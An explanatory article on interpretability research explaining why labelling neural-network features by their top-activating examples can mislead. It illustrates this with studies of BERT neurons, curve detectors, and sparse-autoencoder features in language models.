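# What top-activating examples miss about a feature's function

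## What is a feature, and why is it described by its top examples?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers split the network into small pieces, usually called features, and try to explain what each one does. They most often interpret a feature by looking at the few inputs that activate it most strongly. If those inputs all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, they label it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But most inputs that activate a feature do so much more weakly, and a label based on the top examples doesn't describe how the feature affects the network's output.

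### Neurons, the residual stream and logits

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. The list of activations for all the neurons in a layer is called an activation vector.

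Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

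Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back. An experimenter can therefore add their own vector to the stream, and later layers will process it along with everything else.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token:

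$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7, whatever they were before. This changes the token's probability a lot if it was near 50%, but very little if it was near 0% or 100%. Similarly, image classifiers usually output one logit per class.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are often poor candidates for features because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that this is caused by superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few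 concepts are present at a time.

If that is right, the useful units are directions in the space of activations, and the problem is to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation. This sum is the decoder. The encoder computes the activations:

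$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ are a pattern to compare with $x$, and the offset $c_i$ sets how good the match must be before the feature becomes active at all. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, with weight $\lambda$, and pushes most features to exactly zero on any given input.

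Bricken and colleagues studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features for the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Even a good fit does not prove that a model is really built out of such features, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether it is.

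### How a feature gets its description

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, lists top-activating examples as the simplest way to find out what activates a component. A researcher runs a large body of text or images through the network, records the feature's activations, and keeps the inputs with the highest values. A person or a language model then examines these inputs and describes what they have in common.

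In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 from their top-activating text. Most of the descriptions scored poorly on OpenAI's own test, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Researchers have since applied the same method to SAE features. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with passages from the top 20 examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, also come from top-activating text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a language model at most five examples and has it complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...".

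In vision, researchers can also generate an example instead of finding one in a dataset. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compute how a small change to the input image would alter a neuron's activation, change the image in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without constraints, this produces images full of high-frequency noise that strongly activates the neuron but never occurs in real photographs, so they require, for instance, that the image still activate the neuron after small shifts and rotations. The drawback, they note, is that optimisation generally yields one extreme example, whereas a dataset can supply inputs from the whole range of activations.

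A description is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Tests can measure its specificity, which is how often the described concept is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. If a feature responds to *stop* only after *don't* or *won't*, the description "the word *stop*" would have high specificity but low sensitivity.

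That example comes from EleutherAI, a research group that compared several automatic tests in 2024. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Detection is easier because the model only has to identify which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain tokens marked and has to predict whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

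Some labels have been tested much more than others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, classes the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. To reach the survey's middle grade, the label must predict activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative.

### Why researchers look at the top

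Researchers describe features by their top examples partly because of cost. Running the network is enough to rank inputs by activation, but someone has to judge whether a concept is present in each input. Reading the top 20 costs almost nothing. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people label every image in a dataset costs about $600 for one description of one neuron.

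A feature's top examples also look consistent. One of the SAE features that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Where the feature's activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, so a reader who sees only those tokens can easily name the feature. The case for using top examples is arguably stronger for single neurons, because their weaker activations are often noisy. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) write in *Circuit Insights* that focusing on the highest activations is especially sensible for neurons, although they sample the whole distribution for sparse features.

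And then there is rarity. With fewer than 300 of a million features active on a token, the average feature in the smallest Claude dictionary is active on roughly one token in 3,500. A hundred tokens drawn at random would miss such a feature completely about 97% of the time. Some kind of search for active examples is unavoidable, and sorting by activation is the easiest one to run. (It isn't the only one, since a researcher could also draw at random from the inputs on which the feature is active.)

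Bricken and colleagues also argue, on more theoretical grounds, that interpreting large activations correctly matters most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. In their one-layer model, these larger effects nearly follow from the architecture, because a feature's effect on the logits is almost linear in its activation. They concede that they have no conclusive argument for deeper models.

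Labels based on a feature's top-activating examples can be too narrow or wrong. EleutherAI got better scores by sampling examples from the whole range of activations.

### Ablation and steering

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it and watch the output. For a single SAE feature, the edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comes down to

$$x' = x + \big(a - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

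where $a$ is the activation that the experimenter wants. Setting $a = 0$ ablates the feature. Setting $a$ to some other fixed value clamps it. Everything else in $x$ stays as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the experimenter swapped $x$ for the SAE's reconstruction instead, the damage from the missing part would get mixed up with the effect of the feature.

The other common way to steer is to add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, $x' = x + \alpha d_i$. Clamping sets the feature to the same level on every token, while addition raises it by the same amount from its existing level. A strength of 5 therefore means different things for the two methods.

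When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Templeton and colleagues instead clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. No ordinary input had activated the feature nearly that strongly, so its top-activating examples could not have shown how the model would behave at that value.

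### Two curves

A feature has causes and effects, and a separate curve describes each. The activation curve relates the input to the feature's activation. Inputs have no natural order, so in practice researchers sort them by activation and examine what they contain at each level. The dose-response curve relates the feature's activation to the output. Here the dose is the activation, whether an input produced it or an experimenter imposed it. The same dose can have different effects in different contexts, so a single dose-response curve is normally an average over many prompts.

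Top-activating examples sample one end of the activation curve and contain no information about the dose-response curve. This is easiest to see in an SAE, where a feature's activation depends on its encoder weights $w_i$, while its effect depends on its direction $d_i$ and on what later layers do with it. Replacing $d_i$ with another direction leaves every top example unchanged, as long as the edited vector isn't fed back into the network.

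OpenAI stated this limitation of its GPT-2 descriptions. A neuron that activates on full stops might be raising the chance of a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. EleutherAI found a real example in Pythia, a small language model. The feature activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the describing model could find no pattern in them. The tokens whose logits the feature raises most are *her*, *she*, *herself* and similar words. Bricken and colleagues had already proposed that a good feature needs interpretable activating conditions and interpretable downstream effects, and that the two should agree.

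To see what a dose-response curve can show, suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 10 on ordinary text, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of the word *bridge*. Suppose also that *bridge* would have a probability of 1.8% in a particular sentence without the feature, and that all the other logits stay fixed.

| Dose (activation) | Added to the logit | Probability of *bridge* |
|---|---|---|
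| 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 6 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 8 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.8% |

The top-activating examples would have activations between 8 and 10, where two more units add less than 2 percentage points to the probability. Between 2 and 6, the probability rises by 76 points. Ablating the feature on a top example reduces its activation from 10 to 0 and the probability from 99.8% to 1.8%. This shows that the feature matters, but not that most of the fall happens between 6 and 2.

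A threshold is a dose at which the response changes sharply, here around 4. A regime is a range of doses over which the response behaves in one way. This feature has three, because the response changes little below 2, rises steeply from 2 to 6, and hardly changes above 6. Thresholds and regimes both depend on what one measures. In logits, the same feature's dose-response curve is a straight line, with one regime and no threshold.

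Published work uses these words a little loosely. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds the steering strength at which each feature's measured effect reaches a chosen level. An effect that grows in a straight line also reaches such a level at some strength, so this number need not mark a sharp change. It also depends on the level chosen. In one set of features, the share that never reached the level within the tested strengths rose from 3% to 30% when the level was raised from 0.05 to 0.20. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) is closer to the sense used here. Two of the five traits it steers have a weak regime at low strengths, a usable window at intermediate strengths, and a collapsed regime at high strengths.

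## How can top examples give the wrong description?

Top-activating examples can mislead researchers even about what activates a feature, for three reasons. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly may be unlike the inputs that usually activate it. The dataset limits which inputs can be top examples. And the top examples may share a property that has nothing to do with why they activate the feature.

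### When the extreme isn't typical

Take an invented case. A feature in an image model is active on 10,000 pictures, of which 9,500 show dogs and 500 show snow. The dog pictures have a mean activation of 2 and the snow pictures a mean of 5. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. (The numbers are only illustrative, though a real neuron in an image classifier, ResNet neuron 136, responds to both snow and dogs.)

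A picture needs an activation of about 6.75 to reach the top 20. About one snow picture in 25 reaches that level, but only about one dog picture in a million does, so 99% of the time all 20 are snow pictures. Anyone who read the list would call this a snow feature, but dogs make up 95% of the pictures that activate it and 88% of its summed activation (19,000 out of 21,500).

| Pictures counted | Expected number | Share showing snow |
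|---|---|---|
| All active pictures | 10,000 | 5% |
| Activation above 3 | 1,996 | 24% |
| Activation above 4 | 637 | 66% |
| Activation above 5 | 263 | 95% |
| Activation above 6 | 80 | 99.6% |

The last column shows the specificity of the label "snow" at each cut-off. A researcher who tested the label only on strong activations would find it almost perfect.

Reading further down the list hardly helps. Earlier description methods covered in *FADE* (2025) use 5 to 20 top examples, but even the top 100 would contain only 0.6 pictures of dogs on average. Twenty active pictures picked at random would include plenty of dogs, but 36% of the time they would include no snow.

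Something similar happens in language models. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the text that activates a feature into clusters and describes each cluster separately. The clusters for one neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" covered a wide mixture of concepts.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves that the input that maximises a unit can establish little about the unit's general behaviour, and the proofs extend to top examples from a dataset. It is even possible to deliberately build a network whose top images are misleading. Ordinary training needn't produce such a network, so the method may still work, but the proofs show that it isn't guaranteed to.

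### A bias that the top images hide

A strong cue can hide a weaker one in a feature's top examples. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small classifier to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart. In 40% of the training images, they put squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They placed the shapes randomly in the other images, so this rule held for about 60% of the training set. The classifier partly learned the rule. Its internal vectors for shapes in similar positions were somewhat alike, which wasn't true of a classifier trained without the rule.

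The six images with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. O'Mahony and colleagues then picked six images at random from those with logits near zero. Three showed ovals or hearts on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. The classifier is uncertain near zero, so images whose shape and position disagree tend to fall there. Six images is a tiny sample, but the same pattern appeared with a 90% bias, where the classifier relied so heavily on position that it did little better than chance on a fair test.

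They next used the middle of the range to repair classifiers of real photographs. One classifier separated blonde from non-blonde celebrities in the CelebA dataset. Blonde men make up under 1% of its training photographs, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. The other separated waterbirds from land birds in the Waterbirds dataset, where most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land.

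For each class, the procedure has these steps:

1. Collect the training images whose logit is near zero.
2. Discard images whose labels a second model disputes.
3. Cluster the remaining images by their vectors in the layer before the output.
4. Look at some images from each cluster and choose one that the classifier ought to handle well.
5. Retrain only the final layer, on that cluster plus some randomly chosen training images.

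In CelebA, one cluster contained hair between blonde and brown, and another contained odd lighting and other unusual images. Uncertainty is reasonable in both cases. The remaining cluster contained clearly blonde people with short hair or heavy jaws, and O'Mahony and colleagues retrained on that one. They measured accuracy overall and for whichever group the classifier handled worst:

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
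|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |

The choice of the middle range mattered, because clustering all of CelebA instead produced no cluster that exposed the shortcut. But part of the benefit may come simply from collecting the classifier's mistakes. The 3,839 CelebA images near zero made up 2.4% of the training set but contained 55% of its errors. A rival method, Just Train Twice, finds training examples with high loss and reaches 81.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA and 86.7% in Waterbirds, although it needs group labels for tuning.

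These experiments also concern output logits, not hidden features. The experimenter knows what an output is supposed to mean and can see which images the classifier gets wrong, but has neither advantage with a hidden feature. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

### One BERT neuron with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration of the dataset problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early transformer from Google. BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for a summary token in each sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron. They then ranked 624,712 sentences by each neuron's activation. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering task, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels.

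Neuron 221 seemed to represent something different in each dataset. Its top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from the novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list would support a confident label, but the three labels would be unrelated.

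To see how general this was, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Each set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators checked each set for any property that at least three of the sentences shared.

| Kind of set | Number judged | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
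|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Arguably more worrying, the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there is no reason why an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons should stand for a concept.

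Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's vectors. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest in any given direction are often neighbours and resemble one another. To check this, they compared the top sentences' similarity to one another with their similarity to their nearest neighbours. These two similarities were closer in sets where annotators had found a pattern. The third is human error. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction, and another recorded 1.6.

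The illusion survived when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the rest, and even when they removed the farthest 10%, so a few strange sentences did not produce the whole effect. Such sentences did take many of the top places. The farthest 1% took 48% of them, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, took 56 places.

They did find some meanings that held in all four datasets when they looked at the full range of activations. They sorted each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It moved steadily in the same direction in all four datasets for only about 1.6% of pairs, but this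 would almost never happen by chance.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the illusion to subtle polysemanticity. If that is right, the labels for neuron 221 are incomplete rather than false, and a long enough list of concepts would describe the neuron. If the geometric explanation is right, the list might never be complete, because a fifth dataset could always add a fifth apparent meaning.

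### The dataset limits what can be extreme

As Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out, any method based on activations has to start from a chosen set of inputs. If the dataset in the invented example contained no snow, the same feature's top 20 examples would all be dogs.

A neuron's label can depend on the dataset used to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene classifier with NetDissect, a method that matches a neuron's high activations to labelled concepts. They did this once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

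When Ramaswamy and colleagues scored a neuron on the label from the other dataset, the score was usually too low to count as a match, so these neurons were not simply detecting two things, each visible in one dataset. They suspect the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal and 0.5% of ADE20k. They advise using a dataset that resembles the network's training data.

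SAE features can show the same problem, although they were supposed to have cleaner meanings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues had a language model describe the same features from the ten passages that activated them most strongly in each of four bodies of text: the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. For feature 4081 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model, the description was titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and assembly-language comments on code.

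Feature 7223 of Pythia-160M was much more consistent. It seemed to be about diseases and infections in the first three, and about computer viruses in code. A person can easily see one broad idea behind all four descriptions.

These are selected cases, and it's hard to say how common the bad ones are. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the similarity between descriptions automatically, but the measure barely reflects even an obvious disagreement. Feature 4081 scored 0.81, when the average for Apertus was 0.82. The samples were also small, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each body of text, so the strongest passages found for a rare feature may be far weaker than those in a larger sample. Some features may also be specialised, in which case a description from one kind of text is correct for that kind of text.

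### Accidental patterns

Ten sentences that share one property usually share several. Neuron 221's top Quora sentences are about songs, but they are also questions, name musicians, and contain quotation marks. Any of these properties might have caused the activation, and the list doesn't show which one did. Similarly, a curve detector whose top images included several clocks could be mistaken for a clock detector. An experimenter can find out which property matters by changing one at a time, for example by asking about the meaning of a film instead of a song, and measuring the activation again.

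A real pattern in a feature's top examples doesn't show that the network has learned to use that pattern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result for SAEs with partly random components, which scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

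These scores depend on whether a description predicts activations, so the descriptions do match real patterns. Text has a lot of structure, and even a random direction can respond to some of it quite predictably. A predictable response doesn't show that the pattern has a role in the network's computation.

### What researchers changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended checking every interpretation on several datasets. Since then, the clearest change has been in how researchers test descriptions within one dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also scores descriptions on randomly selected text alone, where activations are usually weak. These scores were considerably lower, although SAE features still beat the baselines. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters looked at each feature's top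 20 examples and at random examples from lower in its activation range, as Bricken and colleagues had done. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores descriptions on ten examples from each tenth of the activation distribution.

Researchers have been slower to change the examples they use to write descriptions. OpenAI's 2023 method used the top 20 of 50,000 inputs because, according to Bau Lab, they worked better than random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) had GPT-4.1 write each description from 40 top examples, but tested it on examples from every tenth of the activation range.

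In October 2026, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* described sampling from across the distribution as typical. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. For the invented feature, that would give about 11 pictures of snow and 19 of dogs, and a reader would probably notice both.

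Some researchers still interpret features from their top examples alone. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) interprets features from their top 50 image patches and then runs its ablations on the same 50 patches, so both the labels and the measured effects come only from the strongest activations. Sampling across the whole activation range helps, but it can't compensate for a narrow dataset.

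### Which features are safe to read from the top

Top examples give a fair picture when the mix of inputs is roughly the same at every level of activation. The simplest case is a feature that responds to only one concept. SAE features should come closer to this than neurons do. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features, the neurons were typically polysemantic and the features were much easier to interpret. This weakens the argument that top examples suit neurons best because their weaker activations are noisy, since the top of a neuron's range may be the only readable part and still not represent the rest.

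Top examples may also be reliable for features tied to a single token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and argues that they may escape the BERT illusion because they should do the same job in any context. As a safeguard, each neuron's top-activating prompts came from at least two different parts of the Pile. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

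Top examples are also adequate when only strong activations matter for the task. Suppose someone used the invented feature as a snow detector that triggered only above an activation of 6. On that dataset, 99.6% of its detections would be correct, and the dogs would almost never trigger it.

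## What does a feature respond to in the rest of its range?

Researchers have examined only a few features closely over their whole range. For most of these, the weaker activations come partly from looser versions of the concept in the top examples and partly from inputs that seem unrelated to it. The share of seemingly unrelated inputs grows as the activation falls. The reason is less clear, because several explanations predict the same pattern.

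### A curve detector from top to bottom

The most thorough study concerns neuron 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b) of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. The neuron's top images contain curves at one orientation, and nine other neurons in the layer respond to curves at other orientations. In 2020, researchers tested whether "curve detector" described the neuron's behaviour in general well. They recorded its value before ReLU so they could also see what made it negative.

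The neuron is active in 11% of cases, and its average value before ReLU is about −200. Above zero, frequency falls exponentially with activation. In an exponential distribution, half of the active cases lie below 0.69 times the mean activation, and one in 10,000 lies above 9.2 times the mean. The top examples can therefore easily have 13 times the activation of the median active case.

One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The images came in equal numbers from each band of 100 activation units. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", which meant a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's own orientation. What the images show changes steadily with the neuron's value:

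| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves at the neuron's orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Opposing curves |

Some images that activated the neuron had the label "unrelated". To find out why, the researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed, which is easy because the value before ReLU is a weighted sum of those neurons' activations. Many of the images turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. (After hundreds of pictures of curves, the labeller had started to see afterimages and couldn't always tell a faint curve from an illusion.)

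Sampling equal numbers of examples from every activation band shows what each level contains, but not how common the level is. When the researchers corrected for this, most of the images labelled as curves seemed to come from cases where the neuron was weakly active or silent. Labelling mistakes could explain a lot of this. If the labeller wrongly saw a curve in 1% of the silent cases, those mistakes would be 0.9% of all cases. With an exponential tail, activations above five times the mean would be only 0.07% of all cases. The researchers therefore didn't report the neuron's sensitivity, and preferred a measure that weights each case by its activation.

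Photographs of curves also differ in many other ways, so the researchers made their own test images. When they rotated photographs, each curve neuron's tuning curve (its activation plotted against orientation) had a bell-shaped peak around the neuron's preferred orientation. As one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. The researchers also drew simple curves, varying the orientation and radius. Some drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs.

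The drawings explain a lot of the weak activations. A straight edge, which is a curve with an infinite radius, produces a partial response at the right orientation. An angle also produces one when either arm lines up with the preferred curve, and the response grows as the corner becomes rounder. Edges and angles partially match the same pattern, so we don't need to suppose that the neuron has a second function. The grading isn't perfectly smooth, though, since some barely visible changes to a drawing moved the activation by several standard deviations.

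Some other neurons in the network respond to curves at more than one angle. Curve detectors in the layers just before 3b also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, which their top images would not show. Neuron 4a:406, in the layer after 3b, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles. These secondary responses were a sign that the label was wrong. Photographs showed that the neuron responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better description.

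### The Arabic-script feature

An experimenter can draw a slightly flatter curve, but it isn't obvious how to write a sentence that is slightly less about neuroscience. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features whose concepts a computer can recognise. Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. They could therefore score each token by how much likelier it is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole:

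$$\log \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(\text{token})}$$

They then compared this score with the activation of their Arabic-script feature:

| Tokens counted | Share in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% |
| Feature barely active | 25% |
| Feature active at any level | 81% |
| Feature activation above 5 | 98% |

At the bottom of the range, three in four tokens aren't in Arabic script, so the label is usually wrong there. But Arabic is still about 190 times as common among these tokens as in the training text, so the weakest activations can't be pure noise. They could be a mixture of noise and real detections.

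Ablating the feature still harmed the model's predictions of Arabic text when the feature was about half as active as in the top examples, though the harm was smaller.

The feature can be zero on Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on all five examples of the prefix *al-*, the Arabic word for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and this feature is typically active only on the last one. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score.

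Some SAE features are even more consistent across their range. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* counts the tokens that activate one feature at each activation level, and all of them are apostrophes. In contrast, the residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes carries different information in different parts of its range. The apostrophe feature does not activate on every apostrophe, however. It also came from a search specifically for features that respond to a small set of tokens, and Bricken and colleagues likewise say they picked their examples for being easy to analyse.

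### From the Golden Gate Bridge to other landmarks

No simple rule can decide whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model judge. They took roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to score how well the feature's description fitted the text:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
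| 1 | It is vaguely related, or related only to text further away |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating text, or fits the text nearby |
| 3 | It clearly identifies the activating text |

Strong activations consistently scored high, and the scores fell as the activation weakened. The content that replaced the main concept varied by feature. The bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The brain-science feature extends from neuroscience to psychology and philosophy. The transit feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and its weak activations include assembly instructions specifying which through-holes to use for particular parts.

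A low score shows that the label doesn't fit a passage, but not whether another concept would. A passage about Alcatraz and a passage about tax law could both score poorly for "Golden Gate Bridge", although the first is evidence of a related concept and the second looks like noise. The scores are therefore reliable evidence that specificity falls, but they don't explain why.

Readers can also easily underestimate how many of a feature's activations are weak. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic displays examples from evenly spaced levels of activation without giving the share of cases at each level. Suppose a feature's activations fall off exponentially, as the curve neuron's do, and their mean is a tenth of the maximum. The lowest tenth of the range would contain 63% of the active cases. The upper half would contain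 0.7%, so five evenly spaced samples from it would represent almost none of the feature's ordinary activity.

The critique argues from Anthropic's chart that the median text activating the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge under Anthropic's rubric. It compares the feature's label to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter agreed that the strongest examples shouldn't settle a feature's meaning, but replied that larger activations should still count for more because removing them harms the model's predictions more.

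The same commenter gave a good reason not to ignore the rest. If a feature were a mixture of the Golden Gate Bridge and positive sentiment, a researcher could understand it perfectly at high activations and still not know what a later layer does with the low ones. One suggestion in the critique is to treat a feature as active only above about half its maximum. In the exponential example, this would discard more than 99% of the cases in which the feature is active.

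The widening also appears in much smaller models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One feature's top examples all concern nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, the examples concern troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan, and a prime minister's return to politics. The label "international conflict" fits most of these, but someone who saw only the top examples would have no reason to suggest it.

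Another of their features responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker examples concern other spacecraft, such as the Huygens probe. Others share only a word with the shuttle examples, such as *shuttled* in a story unrelated to space, or *Enterprise*, the name of a space shuttle, in the name of an aircraft carrier. Kerrigan and colleagues describe it as common for a feature to be clear at the top of its range and noisier lower down, although they show only these two features and six examples from each part of the range.

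Their dictionary may contribute to this because it represents every token with exactly 8 of its 6,144 features, whether or not any of them fits well. A sentence about troop movements may activate the nuclear-weapons feature partly because the dictionary has no feature that fits better.

### Rival readings of a weak activation

Templeton and colleagues propose several explanations for the fall in specificity, but don't choose between them. Weak activations might represent low confidence or related ideas. They might also come from overlap between features, an imperfect dictionary or an inaccurate description. Intensity is another possibility, because a concept can be clearly present but only to a small degree. These readings predict different things, so experiments could separate them:

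| Reading | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Low intensity | Activation rises steadily as an experimenter strengthens the concept and changes nothing else |
| Low confidence | A clarifying detail moves the activation close to zero or close to the top |
| A related concept | Clear examples of the related concept reliably produce a middling activation |
| Overlap with another feature | Removing the other feature removes the weak activation |
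| A fault of the dictionary | The weak activation is absent from other dictionaries for the same network |
| A wrong description | Another description fits the strong and weak examples, and also predicts new ones |

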